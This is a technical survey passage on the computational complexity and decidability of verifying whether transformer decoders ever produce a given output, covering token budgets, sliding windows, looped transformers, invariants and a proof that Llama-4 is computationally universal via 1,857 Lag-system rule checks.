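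When $T$ is in binary, a similar idea works with nondeterministic Turing machines, which may have a choice between two table entries at each step. The decoder gives the two corresponding tokens equal probability. The sampled token becomes part of the text, so later passes can depend on the choice. Deciding whether such a machine can halt within $T$ steps is NEXPTIME-complete. Xia and colleagues state matching results for transformers that count as accepting when at least one possible run accepts, with polynomial budgets giving NP and exponential budgets giving NEXPTIME.

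Sampled decoding is probably harder than greedy decoding here because even one prompt can have $2^T$ runs if two tokens are possible at each step. For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, this number has about 300,000 digits.

A developer may care less about whether X is possible than about whether its probability exceeds, say, one in a million. To answer this exactly, a verifier generally has to add up the probabilities of all runs that contain X. If $T$ is written in unary, polynomial memory is enough, since the verifier can go through the runs one by one and keep only the total.

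Undecidability at log precision requires numbers that gain bits as the run gets longer. The hardness results for a token budget $T$ don't need this, because $T$ is part of the input and the network can have as many bits as $T$ requires. In the construction by Pérez and colleagues, a run of a million tokens needs about 100 bits per number, and a run of $10^{12}$ tokens needs about 200. The number of bits is roughly proportional to the number of digits in $T$, so the network stays small.

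Brösamle and Eckstein's construction suggests that ordinary 16-bit numbers are enough even for very long budgets. The construction requires a time limit set in advance, which the token budget provides.

### Long budgets in a few digits

A question stays in the same column of the table when the budget rises from 100 to 10,000 tokens. With $T$ in unary, the problem remains P-complete for one prompt and NP-complete for many prompts. But the verifier has to do far more work, because each additional token needs its own forward pass over a longer text than the one before.

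When $T$ is written in binary, a few digits can allow a very long run. For some models, we can still work out a late token without simulating the run. For example, a model that alternates between "a" and "b" forever, starting with "a", writes "b" as every even-numbered token, including the trillionth.

Because the problem is EXPTIME-complete, no algorithm can predict the outcome for every model in time polynomial in the number of digits of $T$. This is proven, unlike the widely held belief that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms.

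The time hierarchy theorem implies the stronger result that no algorithm can answer every such question in time $T^{0.9}$, even with an additional factor that is polynomial in the length of the question. Otherwise, a Turing machine could solve every problem that takes $2^n$ steps in about $2^{0.9n}$ steps, which the theorem rules out. Simulating the model takes about $T^2$ steps, so a general method could be only somewhat faster than simulation.

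Using several processors probably doesn't help much either. Theorists consider P-complete problems the least suited to parallel computing of all problems in P. If a parallel algorithm could answer the one-prompt question dramatically faster than running the passes one after another, every problem in P would have a parallel algorithm with a similar speedup.

The same limits apply to the single decoder that simulates a universal Turing machine, even though only its prompt and budget can vary.

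### Checking a finished transcript

Generating a transcript takes $T$ forward passes in sequence, because each pass depends on the previous token, but checking a finished transcript takes only one. A decoder's mask hides later tokens from each position, so the values at a position don't depend on what follows it. One pass over the whole transcript produces the next-token scores at every position, and the verifier only has to compare these scores with the tokens in the transcript.

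For example, the toy model from the introduction turned the prompt "a b" into "a b a b stop". In a single pass over the first four tokens, the highest-scoring next token is "a" at the second position, "b" at the third and "stop" at the fourth. These match the transcript, so the run is genuine. A claimed transcript of "a b b stop" would fail the check at the second position, where "a" scores higher than "b".

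Under sampled decoding, the verifier instead checks that each token's probability was above the cut-off. This shows that the run was possible, but not that it happened.

For a fixed network at log precision, this check is in TC⁰, since it consists of one forward pass and some comparisons at each position. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows that checking whether every step in a chain of deductions is valid, and whether the chain leads from the starting point to the goal, is also in TC⁰, because each step can be checked separately. Passing the first check doesn't guarantee passing the second, since a model's genuine transcript can still contain an invalid deduction.

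*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that the model produces its final answer in one forward pass after the chain of thought ends. A constant-depth circuit that reads the prompt and the finished chain can therefore be right at least as often as the model. This remains true if someone alters the chain before the model answers. All the multi-step work takes place while the model writes the chain, but a person may not be able to follow it, because the proof doesn't require the tokens to be meaningful to a human reader.

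A prompt and a transcript containing X are thus a certificate that the model can misbehave. This certificate has at most $n + T$ tokens, and anyone with access to the weights can check it. A complete transcript without X also certifies safety up to the budget for one prompt under greedy decoding. No comparably short certificate of safety is known for many prompts or many possible runs. Even the certificate of misbehaviour may be too long to store if the budget is a trillion tokens.

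Rounding can make the check reject a genuine greedy transcript, because software may add numbers in a different order when it processes a whole transcript than when it generates one token at a time. The verifier therefore has to add them in the same order as the original run or allow for small differences in the scores.

### Unrolling the decoder

Verifiers for ordinary neural networks are built for networks without loops. A budget of $T$ tokens lets the verifier unroll the decoding loop into $T$ copies of the network, connecting the token chosen by each copy to the input of the next. The result is one large network that runs once and has size polynomial in $T$. This also shows why a budget in unary adds so little to the complexity class, because a question about decoding becomes a question about a larger forward pass.

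The copies can share most of their work. The values at earlier positions stay the same, so each new copy only has to process one new position.

As an example, take a small hypothetical decoder with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and, at every position, 3,000 ReLUs. The prompt has 200 tokens. The unrolled network then has the following size:

| | $T = 1$ | $T = 100$ | $T = 10{,}000$ |
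|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 200 | 299 | 10,199 |
| ReLUs | 7.2 million | 10.8 million | 367 million |
| Attention weights | 2.9 million | 6.5 million | 7.5 billion |
| Layers in sequence | 12 | 1,200 | 120,000 |

The model processes $200 + T - 1$ positions, because it doesn't have to process the last token it writes. Each position attends to itself and all earlier positions, so with $m$ positions, each of the decoder's 144 attention heads has $m(m+1)/2$ attention weights.

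Raising the budget from 1 to 100 tokens increases the number of ReLUs by only half and roughly doubles the number of attention weights, since most of the text is still the prompt. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the ReLUs by 34 and the attention weights by about 1,160. Once the budget is much larger than the prompt, doubling it roughly quadruples the number of attention weights. Without sharing, the copies for 10,000 tokens would have about 52 million positions instead of 10,199.

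These numbers describe only the network that the verifier has to analyse, and analysing it can take exponentially longer than running it once. A verifier that splits cases by which ReLUs are active has 51 times as many ReLUs to consider for 10,000 tokens as for one.

Depth is also a problem for verifiers that propagate bounds, because worst-case errors can compound at each layer. A network unrolled for 100 tokens has 1,200 layers in sequence.

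Selecting a token between two copies also causes difficulties. If the bounds are too loose to show which token scores highest, the verifier has to follow every candidate or combine them into an even wider range. With two candidates at each of 100 steps, there are $2^{100}$ continuations, or about $10^{30}$, even if the model could produce only a few of them.

None of these difficulties arise when the verifier only has to check a known transcript. For 10,000 tokens, it still calculates the same 7.5 billion attention weights, but it can run all 10,199 positions through the 12 layers together.

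## Unlimited steps in a fixed memory

A token budget makes verification decidable by limiting how long a model can run. Limiting the model's memory also makes verification decidable, even if the model may write tokens forever. The simplest such limit is a context window of $s$ tokens, where each new token depends only on the most recent $s$ tokens.

### Why long runs repeat

A model with three ordinary tokens, "a", "b" and "c", a separate "stop" token and a window of four tokens has $3^4 = 81$ possible full windows. Under greedy decoding, the window determines the next token and therefore the next window. If the same window occurs twice, the model keeps repeating everything it generated in between.

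Suppose the prompt fills the window and the model writes 81 tokens without stopping. It has then gone through 82 windows, counting the first. At least two must be the same, so the run will never stop. A prompt of one token takes three further steps to fill the window, which raises the limit to 84 tokens.

With $k$ ordinary tokens and a window of $s$ tokens, a greedy run that starts from a full window and writes $k^s$ tokens without stopping will never stop. No smaller number works for every model. For example, with two ordinary tokens and a window of three, a model can extend the prompt "a a a" to "a a a b a b b b a a", going through all eight possible windows before it stops.

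For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 128,000, the bound is

$$100{,}000^{128{,}000} = 10^{640{,}000}.$$

A model writing a million tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced about $4 \times 10^{23}$ tokens. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that most possible windows are not valid language, and estimates that only a small number $b$ of tokens can plausibly follow each token. If $b$ is 10, about $10^{128{,}004}$ windows remain. That is still far too many to check, and a verifier could exclude the others only after proving that the model never produces them.

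The bound doesn't depend on numerical precision, because only tokens carry over from one step to the next. But it requires the same window to always lead to the same token. If the order of additions varies with the server's traffic, a repeated window doesn't prove that the run will repeat. Position encodings must also depend only on a token's place in the window, not on how many tokens the model has written since the start.

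Some software limits each attention layer to the last $s$ positions but keeps the values it calculated earlier. The value at the oldest visible position can then contain information about older tokens, so with $L$ layers the next token can depend on the last $L(s-1)+1$ tokens. For twelve layers and a window of four, that is 37 tokens. If the vocabulary has three ordinary tokens, the number of possible sequences rises from 81 to about $4.5 \times 10^{17}$, which is still finite.

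### Detecting a loop

To show that a particular run never stops, a verifier only has to find one repeated window. It can do this without storing every window by running two copies of the model on the same prompt, with one writing two tokens for each token the other writes. If the run enters a loop, the faster copy eventually catches up with the slower one, and their windows match. This takes at most about three forward passes for every token up to the first repetition.

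The whole window has to repeat, not just a phrase, before the verifier can conclude that the model will never stop. If a model with a window of 128,000 tokens starts repeating a ten-token phrase, it must repeat the phrase about 12,800 times to meet this condition.

To check many prompts at once, the verifier can use bounded model checking, a method from hardware and software verification. It unrolls a system for $m$ steps and searches for a violation within those steps. If it finds none, a violation could still occur after step $m$, unless $m$ is at least a completeness threshold, which is a number of steps within which a violation must occur if one can occur at all.

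To check whether a model ever writes X, $k^s + s$ tokens is a completeness threshold. The extra $s$ tokens allow for prompts that don't fill the window. The threshold also holds for sampled decoding with a probability cut-off. If a run leads to X and visits some window twice, removing everything between the two visits gives a shorter run that also leads to X. The shortest run that leads to X therefore never repeats a window.

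A particular model may have a much lower threshold. For example, a few tokens are enough for a model that only alternates between "a" and "b". But finding the lowest threshold can be as hard as answering the original question.

### Random runs through finitely many windows

Under sampled decoding, the windows form a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) derives this chain for every model with a finite vocabulary and window. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, the chain has 14 states: two windows of one token, four of two and eight of three.

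Solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per window then gives the probability that a run ever writes X. This calculation is easy for 14 windows but impossible in practice for $10^{640{,}000}$.

Zekri and colleagues trained a small model with 14 states and examined how many tokens it must generate before the prompt stops influencing its output. They varied the temperature, the number by which all scores are divided before softmax. The prompt's influence disappeared after about 30 tokens at a temperature of 2 and after about 300 at a temperature of 1, but at 0.2 it persisted even after a million tokens. So even with 14 states, one very long sample at a low temperature can miss behaviour that other prompts produce.

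A verifier could instead look for a smaller system with nearly the same behaviour. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) reduces decoders to weighted automata, which have finitely many states and assign a number to each text. The method for learning such an automaton needs matrices whose size grows as $k^{2\theta}$, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\theta$ is the length at which the analysis cuts off texts. With 100,000 tokens and a cut-off of two, $k^{2\theta}$ is $10^{20}$. The researchers have not yet implemented the method for real transformers.

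### A counter in a sliding window

Some models with a short window do run for an exponentially long time before they stop. For example, a window of three tokens can hold a three-digit binary number, with the lowest digit first. A decoder can keep adding one to it by rewriting it digit by digit:

1. The oldest token in the window contains the digit to be rewritten. The newest token records whether there is a carry.
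2. The model adds the carry to the digit and writes a new token with the result and the new carry.
3. A mark on the lowest digit tells the model to start a new round, in which it adds one again. If the previous round ended with a carry, the model stops instead.

Starting from 000, the rounds produce 100, 010, 110, 001, 101, 011, 111 and again 000, this time with a carry. The model then stops, having written 24 tokens. With $s$ digits it writes $s \cdot 2^s$ tokens, or about $10^{32}$ for a window of 100, although it has only six ordinary tokens. If it writes X instead of "stop", an unrolling must cover about $10^{32}$ steps to reach the violation.

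Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, use the same mechanism to simulate any Turing machine that has a limited tape. Their construction uses a Post machine as an intermediate step. A Post machine stores its data in a queue, and at each step it removes the symbol at the front and adds one at the back. A sliding window behaves the same way, because the oldest token drops out whenever the model writes a new one.

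The transformer needs only one layer with one attention head. Every token contains a tape symbol and a machine state. The position encoding gives the oldest token in a full window a score of 2, the newest 1 and all others 0. Hard attention therefore retrieves the symbol from the oldest token, while the state comes from the newest. A feed-forward network looks up this combination in the machine's table and writes the next token. Until the window is full, no token has a score of 2, so attention picks the newest token, which causes the network to write a blank symbol.

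The Post machine's queue moves in only one direction, so to simulate a Turing machine's head moving one cell to the left, it has to rotate almost the whole queue. One step on a tape of $s$ cells can therefore take about $s$ tokens, and $t$ steps can take about $t \cdot s$. Ignoring constant factors, a machine that takes a million steps on 1,000 cells would need about a billion tokens. The constructions with full history need only about a million, but the last token may depend on the first.

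### Windows and memory

The simulation works in the other direction as well. A Turing machine can store the last $s$ tokens, calculate the next one in a working area of similar size and then overwrite the oldest. Li and Wang conclude that

$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)]$$

for every function $s(n) \geq n$ that never decreases. $\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)]$ contains the yes-or-no problems that a transformer of constant size can solve with a window of about $s(n)$ tokens and as many steps as it needs. $\mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)]$ contains those that a Turing machine can solve with about $s(n)$ cells of memory.

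Transformers with a polynomial window can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, but if they are limited to a polynomial number of tokens, they can solve only problems in P. The gap is probably large, because many problems need little memory but seem to need a lot of time. One is determining whether a logical formula with alternating "for all" and "there exists" is true.

*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, which Li and Wang published later in 2025, reduces the number of tokens per machine step. They split each tape into two stacks, one for the cells on each side of the head. Moving the head then means moving the top symbol of one stack to the other.

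Each stack consists of several queues of increasing size. The symbols near the top are in the smallest queue, which takes little time to rotate. When this queue is full, half its contents move to the next larger one, and when it is empty, symbols move back. The larger queues take longer to rotate, but the machine rarely uses them. Each attention head reads from one queue by looking back a fixed number of tokens.

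A transformer with $K$ attention heads in total needs about $s^{6k/K}$ tokens to simulate each step of a machine with $k$ tapes. A decoder with 12 layers of 12 heads has $K = 144$. If it simulates a machine with two tapes and a million cells, it needs roughly three tokens per step instead of a million, again ignoring constant factors. Li and Wang leave open whether this overhead can be constant and whether training would find such weights.

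### Universal, but decidable

Li and Wang describe their transformers as Turing-complete at fixed precision, while Qiao and colleagues proved that a single fixed-precision transformer can't simulate every Turing machine. The results are compatible because the two groups treat position encodings differently. In Li and Wang's construction, the encoding must pick out the token exactly $s-1$ places back, so it changes with the size of the window. They count the encoding as part of the architecture, separate from the learned weights, which stay the same. In their second paper, they state that the memory limit must be known in advance.

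Like a preset time limit, a fixed window prevents the halting reduction, because we would have to choose the window before knowing how much memory the machine needs. Every verification question about these transformers specifies a window, so a verifier can calculate the threshold $k^s + s$. One algorithm therefore decides all such questions, even though the transformers can together compute everything computable.

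Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that results of this type should not count as Turing-completeness, because they require a larger model for each larger task. They compare this with circuits, where every problem that a Turing machine can solve has a suitable circuit for each input length, but no single circuit is universal. Only two of the constructions they reviewed use constant precision, and both still need a growing window.

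They then examine what one fixed transformer can do if other software decides which part of the text it reads. In the simplest system, the model replaces a full window with a short summary and continues reading the prompt. However long the prompt is, the system's memory holds only one window of text. The system can therefore solve only problems that a finite automaton can solve, so it can't check whether a long text is a palindrome.

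In another system, the software keeps the entire text in a queue outside the model. At each step, the model reads the first few tokens, then the software removes the first one and adds the model's output to the back, so the queue stays as long as the prompt. Cui and colleagues show that a transformer used this way, with a window of only two tokens, can simulate any Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input.

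These systems differ in what a verifier can decide, as follows from standard results about automata:

| When the text exceeds the window | Memory | Does X appear on this prompt? | Does X appear on any prompt, of any length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary replaces it | Constant | Decidable | Decidable |
| A queue of constant length holds it | Proportional to the prompt | Decidable | Undecidable |

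The problem becomes undecidable because longer prompts provide more memory. We can build a model that ignores the content of its prompt and uses the space to simulate a Turing machine on an empty tape. The model writes X if the machine halts before the space runs out, so some prompt leads to X if and only if the machine halts. Every run of such a model either stops or repeats itself, and every number in it has fixed precision, but no general method can decide whether some prompt leads a given model to write X.

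If each step may add two tokens to the queue while removing only one, the memory can grow during a run. Cui and colleagues cite a proof that such systems are Turing-complete and sketch how a transformer could replace the rule that chooses the tokens. The question about a single prompt is then undecidable too.

### What verification costs with a fixed window

Counting to $k^s + s$ takes exponentially long but needs little memory. For the window of 128,000 tokens, the counter takes up about 2.1 million bits, or 266 kilobytes. Besides the counter, the verifier needs to store only the current window and the intermediate results of one forward pass. The problem is therefore in PSPACE when the window size is written in unary.

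Deciding whether such a decoder ever writes X is also PSPACE-hard. Deciding whether a Turing machine halts without using more than $s$ cells is PSPACE-complete, and Li and Wang's decoder can simulate the machine with a window proportional to $s$ and write X when the machine halts. A fast general method for verifying such decoders would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. The hardness result holds even for decoders with one layer and one head, although it relies on hard attention.

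The following table compares the results for windows with those for full history at log precision. Both sets of results follow from the simulations and are not published theorems. The prompt limit $n$ is written in unary.

| Memory and tokens | One prompt, greedy | All prompts up to $n$ tokens, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, budget in unary | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Full history, budget in binary | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
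| Window in unary, no budget | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Window in binary, no budget | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Full history, no budget | Undecidable | Undecidable |

With a window, checking many prompts is no harder in this classification than checking one, because the verifier can check the prompts in turn, reusing the same memory. Sampled decoding with a cut-off doesn't change the classification either, because by Savitch's theorem any problem solvable in polynomial memory with guessing is also solvable in polynomial memory without it.

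PSPACE is contained in EXPTIME, so in the worst case a model with unlimited tokens and a window whose length is written in unary is no harder to verify than a model with full history and a token budget written in digits.

### Erasing and summarising the chain of thought

A plain sliding window always drops the oldest token, even if later steps depend on it. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the model mark what can be deleted. The model writes one marker before a subproblem, another between the working and the answer, and a third after the answer. The software then deletes the working and the markers and keeps the answer. To calculate $(3+4) \times (2+6)$, for example, the model can work out the first bracket, keep only the 7 and go on to the second. Subproblems can be nested, like function calls in a program.

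Letting the model erase its working makes the text much shorter. For logical formulas with ten variables and alternating "for all" and "there exists", the longest text fell from 151,661 tokens to 649. The researchers also trained transformers with 25 million parameters on a puzzle about five houses and their occupants. With a context of 2,048 tokens, the model solved 97 percent of the test puzzles when it could erase its working and 25 percent when it could not.

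In theory, PENCIL can simulate a Turing machine that takes $t$ steps on $s$ cells by generating about $t$ tokens, while keeping the text to about $s$ tokens by replacing the record of past steps with a summary of the current tape. If the tape has 100 cells, a summary takes about 100 tokens, so writing one after every step would multiply the number of tokens generated by about 100. PENCIL instead waits until the text is twice as long as the summary would be. About 100 steps then pass between summaries, so summarising only roughly doubles the number of tokens generated. The text never grows much beyond 300 tokens.

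PENCIL's construction needs precision that grows with the logarithm of the memory. Brösamle and Eckstein again keep the precision low and enlarge the network. With summaries, the network's depth and width depend on the logarithm of a memory limit rather than a time limit, so the simulation can continue for as long as the machine stays within that memory limit, possibly forever.

Their Sudoku experiments show how long such runs can get. A 12-layer model wrote segments of 512 tokens, each followed by a summary of the search so far. The researchers trained it only on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens to solve without summaries. It solved 99.96 percent of 10,000 test puzzles, and 92 of the 100 hardest, which take between one and nine million tokens. Harder puzzles require a longer search but no more memory, so the model never had to read a longer text than in training.

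Summaries also make loops easier to detect. Each segment depends only on the summary before it, so under greedy decoding, if the same summary appears twice, the run will repeat. If a summary has at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about $10^{5{,}000}$ possible summaries, which is far fewer than $10^{640{,}000}$ but still too many to check.

Verification remains decidable only if the total memory has a limit. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's erasing rule with a separate memory. The number of possible situations in any such system depends on the contents of that memory as well as the text in the window. If the memory can grow without limit, the pigeonhole argument no longer applies, even if the text in the window stays short.

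### Loops inside the model

A looped transformer repeats its layers instead of writing intermediate tokens. It feeds its last layer's output back into the first layer and chooses a token only after several rounds. If the number of rounds is fixed, this is equivalent to a deeper forward pass, so the results for a single forward pass still apply. For example, twelve layers repeated eight times are equivalent to 96 layers with repeated weights.

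If the loop continues until the network signals that it has finished, no fixed depth is enough. But at fixed precision and with a prompt of fixed length, the network has finitely many internal states, at most $2^{ndb}$ for $n$ positions, $d$ numbers per position and $b$ bits per number. For 1,000 positions with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, this is about $10^{19{,}700{,}000}$, compared with $10^{5{,}000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Looping inside the network therefore makes the completeness threshold far larger, but verification stays decidable. It is again PSPACE-complete, because a few feed-forward layers can carry out one step of a machine whose tape they store as zeros and ones.

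Unlimited precision removes the bound, because a single number can then hold a stack of any length. The network adds a binary digit $d$ to a stack $x$ by calculating $(x+d)/2$. Adding 1, 0 and 1 to an empty stack gives 0.1, then 0.01 and then 0.101 in binary. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used such stacks to prove that recurrent networks with exact fractions can simulate any Turing machine. With only 16 digits after the point, the seventeenth addition would push out the first digit added.

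In 2023, Giannou and colleagues showed that a looped transformer can act as a small programmable computer. Its input contains a program and its memory, and each pass through the layers carries out one instruction. According to Cui and colleagues, this construction has a context window as long as the input and needs precision that grows with the logarithm of that length. A computation that uses more memory therefore needs a longer input and more bits of precision, even though the loop can run indefinitely.

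In 2025, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues presented a language model with such a loop. It has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats a block of layers before choosing each token. The number of repetitions can vary, and the model can stop early once further repetitions barely change its prediction. As long as the number of repetitions has a maximum, choosing a token remains a bounded calculation, and only the decoding loop around it can run forever.

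### Invariants instead of unrolling

Unrolling checks steps one at a time, but an inductive invariant can cover all of them at once. Such an invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If the condition also rules out the violation, the violation can never occur.

Suppose a recurrent network stores a single number $h$, which starts at 0. In each step it reads an input $x$ between 0 and 1 and replaces $h$ with $\tfrac12 h + x$. Unrolling ten steps shows only that $h$ stays below 2 for those ten steps. To prove that $0 \leq h \leq 2$ holds for runs of any length, the verifier only has to check one step, because if $h$ is at most 2, the next value is at most $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + 1 = 2$.

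The same method works for decoders. Suppose a model writes X only if the window already contains the token "key", and writes "key" only if the window already contains "key" or X. The condition "the window contains neither token" is then an invariant, so the model never writes X after a prompt that contains neither token. To prove this, the verifier has to show that no window without the two tokens makes a single forward pass choose either of them. This is still hard to show, but the proof covers an unlimited number of generated tokens. The method also approves some models that the simpler check from the halting discussion rejects, because it considers only windows that satisfy the condition.

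In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), Jacoby, Barrett and Katz tested a prototype program that searches for invariants. Once it finds one, it can replace the recurrent network with a loop-free network and pass that to an ordinary verifier. On speaker-recognition networks, the prototype was orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier tool, which unrolled the network. These networks were tiny compared with a language model and had no attention.

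Every safe model with a finite window has an invariant, namely the set of all windows it can reach, but this set may have no short description. If every safe model had an invariant of polynomial size that an efficient program could evaluate, a verifier could guess the invariant and then check it with one question about a single forward pass. PSPACE would then collapse to a class just above NP, which few complexity theorists expect. Some safe models therefore probably have no such invariant.

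## A trained language model shown universal by 1,857 finite checks

The universal transformers described above have hand-chosen weights, which training might never produce. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) instead uses a trained model, Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, with its weights unchanged. The paper proves that the model can run any program if simple software keeps feeding it pieces of a growing string. The experimental part of the proof is a set of 1,857 short prompts, each with one correct answer.

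### Reading at the front, writing at the back

The proof uses a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols, looks up the rule for them, appends the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If no rule applies, it stops.

In the following example, the system reads two symbols at a time, and one symbol in the string has a star. Each step moves the first symbol to the end of the string, where it has a star if the second symbol had one and no star otherwise.

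| Step | Reads | Appends | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | a b c* d |
| 1 | a b | a | b c* d a |
| 2 | b c* | b* | c* d a b* |
| 3 | c* d | c | d a b* c |
| 4 | d a | d | a b* c d |

After four steps the letters are back in their original order, but the star has moved from "c" to "b". A Lag system can therefore move a marker along a string even though it reads only the front. If the string represents a Turing machine's tape and the marker represents its head, the head has moved left.

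### From 15 states to 1,857 rules

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) gives a procedure that turns any Turing machine into a Lag system whose rules read two symbols. The paper applies this procedure to a very small universal machine by Neary and Woods, with 15 states (A to O) and two tape symbols (0 and 1).

Each symbol of the Lag system has three parts: the content of a tape cell (0, 1 or an end marker), the machine's state if the head is at that cell, and a control mark that the rules use while the head is moving. Suppose the string is "0 1C 1 #", so the machine is in state C and reads the first 1. According to its table, it must write 0, move left and enter state E. One rule replaces "1C" with "0E" and a mark for a left move. After the string has gone round once, the rules move the E one cell to the left and remove the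 mark. After eight steps the string is "0E 0 1 #".

Moving the head right is much harder. A rule's output depends only on a symbol and the one after it, so information can only travel left. To move the head one cell to the right, the rules send marks leftwards around the whole string until they reach the cell to the right of the head. Two of these marks are a fast one and a slow one, and the slow mark advances one cell each time the fast mark completes a circuit. When the slow mark reaches that cell, a final signal fixes the head there.

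When the string has $n$ symbols, a move to the left takes $2n$ steps and a move to the right takes $n(n-1)^2 + 3n$ steps. For a string of 100 symbols, a left move takes 200 steps and a right move takes 980,400.

Moves to the right also account for most of the alphabet, 189 of its 249 symbols. The machine can enter seven of its states by moving right, and each of these needs nine marks for each of the three cell contents. Of the other 60 symbols, 3 are for cells without the head, 45 are for cells with the head in one of the 15 states, and 12 handle moves to the left. Lewandowski and colleagues count 1,857 rules for the 249 symbols.

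All but 14 of the rules append one symbol, which leaves the length of the string unchanged. The other 14 apply when the head reaches the end marker. They append two symbols, a blank cell and a new end marker, so the tape grows by one cell. Without these 14 rules, the system would be a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine confined to the space its input occupies. Every run would then either halt or loop, and a verifier could decide which.

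### Making Llama-4 follow the rules

Lewandowski and colleagues represent each of the 249 symbols by its own pair of tokens and use one more pair to mark the end of an answer. A system prompt, a fixed text placed before every input, lists all the rules. The rules alone take up more than 11,000 tokens.

In the test of each rule, the model receives the system prompt followed by the two symbols that the rule reads. Under greedy decoding, it must write the correct output and then the end code. An automated trial-and-error search found a suitable prompt, starting from a description of the task and using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. With the final prompt, Llama-4 carried out all 1,857 rules correctly.

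The model generates only 7,456 tokens in the whole check, four per answer for most rules and six for the 14 that lengthen the string. The task is also simple, since the prompt already contains every answer and the model only has to find the right entry.

The 2024 proof used Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 and an earlier version of the system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Lewandowski and colleagues then repeated it with 1,857 rules on Gemini-1.5-Pro-002, but Google withdrew that model, so people outside the company can no longer check the result. They chose Llama-4 because its weights are public, so others can repeat the check.

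### What the finite check proves

A proof by induction extends the 1,857 checks to runs of any length. Suppose the string of token pairs matches the Lag system's string after some number of steps. The software gives the model the system prompt and the first two symbols of the string. This input is among those already checked, so the model's answer is the output of the correct rule. The software appends the answer without the end code and moves on by one symbol, and the two strings match again.

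This works because each call starts afresh. The model never receives the rest of the string or its own earlier answers, so even a run of a trillion steps contains only inputs that were checked. Fixed precision isn't a problem either, because the inputs don't grow during the run. This is compatible with the result of Qiao and colleagues that a fixed-precision transformer can't simulate every Turing machine, because their result concerns a model that has to process the whole text itself.

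The universal machine halts only when it reads a 1 in state J, so running Llama-4 in this way produces the symbol "1J" if and only if the simulated program halts. By the halting reduction, no algorithm can determine for every starting string whether this will happen, even though the weights, the system prompt and the software are fixed and only the string varies.

| What the verifier asks about | Does Llama-4 ever write "1J"? |
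|---|---|
| One call on two given symbols | Decidable with a single short run |
| The loop, with a limit on the length of the string | Decidable, because some string must eventually repeat |
| The loop, with no limit on the string | Undecidable |

Each of the model's answers is easy to check, and checking 1,857 of them proves that a question about using those same answers repeatedly is undecidable.

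### What lies outside the network

The proof uses three things that are not part of the transformer. The string serves as memory and can grow without limit. The sliding window selects two symbols from the string and advances by one symbol after each call. The outer loop puts the system prompt in front of the window, calls the model until it writes the end code, removes that code, appends the answer and stops the run when "1J" appears. Somebody also has to translate the program into a starting string.

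In ordinary decoding, which chat software usually uses, each new token directly follows the text the model has just read. In the loop, the model's answer goes at the end of the string, which may be millions of symbols away from the window. Schuurmans and colleagues concede that this might seem peculiar, because models are trained to predict the next token after their context.

Lewandowski and colleagues point out that their form of decoding is the same as the conventional one as long as the input and output fit in the model's context window. This holds for the general definition, but the proof uses a window of two symbols from the first step, even when the whole string would fit, so the proof doesn't show that a conversation with Llama-4 can run arbitrary programs. With an ordinary sliding window that drops old tokens, verification is decidable.

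### Untrained networks

The 2024 paper ended with a conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly already a universal computer, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. Lewandowski and colleagues tested a version of this conjecture on small networks by freezing the random weights and training only a codebook, which assigns a list of numbers to each of the 249 symbols and to the end code.

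To apply a rule, the software looks up the lists for two symbols and feeds them to the random network. It then rounds the network's output to the nearest list in the codebook, and the symbol for that list is the answer. Training adjusts the codebook until all 1,857 rules give the correct answer. Each symbol must have a different list so that the software can translate the answers back into symbols.

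The researchers tried three architectures: an attention network with eight heads, a recurrent network, and a network that updates some of its own weights by gradient descent as it reads. They trained each from 30 random initialisations. With lists of 64 numbers, every run produced a working codebook within the limit of 20,000 training iterations, and some needed only about 1,000. Networks below a certain size failed, and that size differed between architectures.

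Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't give it its computational power. However, the codebook itself contains a lot of information. It has 16,000 adjustable values (64 for each of 250 codes), and each can hold several bits. The complete rule table takes only about 15,000 bits (1,857 choices among 249 symbols, at about eight bits each), so the codebook has more than enough room for everything specific to the universal machine.

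The codebook treats each symbol separately, but a rule depends on two symbols together, so the random network is still needed to combine them. Since three quite different architectures all worked, almost any sufficiently complicated way of combining two lists of numbers may work.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports a similar result on four algorithmic tasks. Transformers with frozen random layers reached perfect accuracy on all four when researchers trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, and the unembeddings, which turn numbers back into token scores. Training just one of the two was generally not enough. This supports the view that random layers are a usable processor, but also that the translation into and out of them accounts for much of the performance.

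*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) makes a similar-sounding claim about random transformers, but it uses "universal" to mean able to approximate functions. A random transformer can do this by computing a weighted average of examples. The result doesn't involve an unlimited run or make any verification question undecidable.

### Does the universality belong to the model or to the loop?

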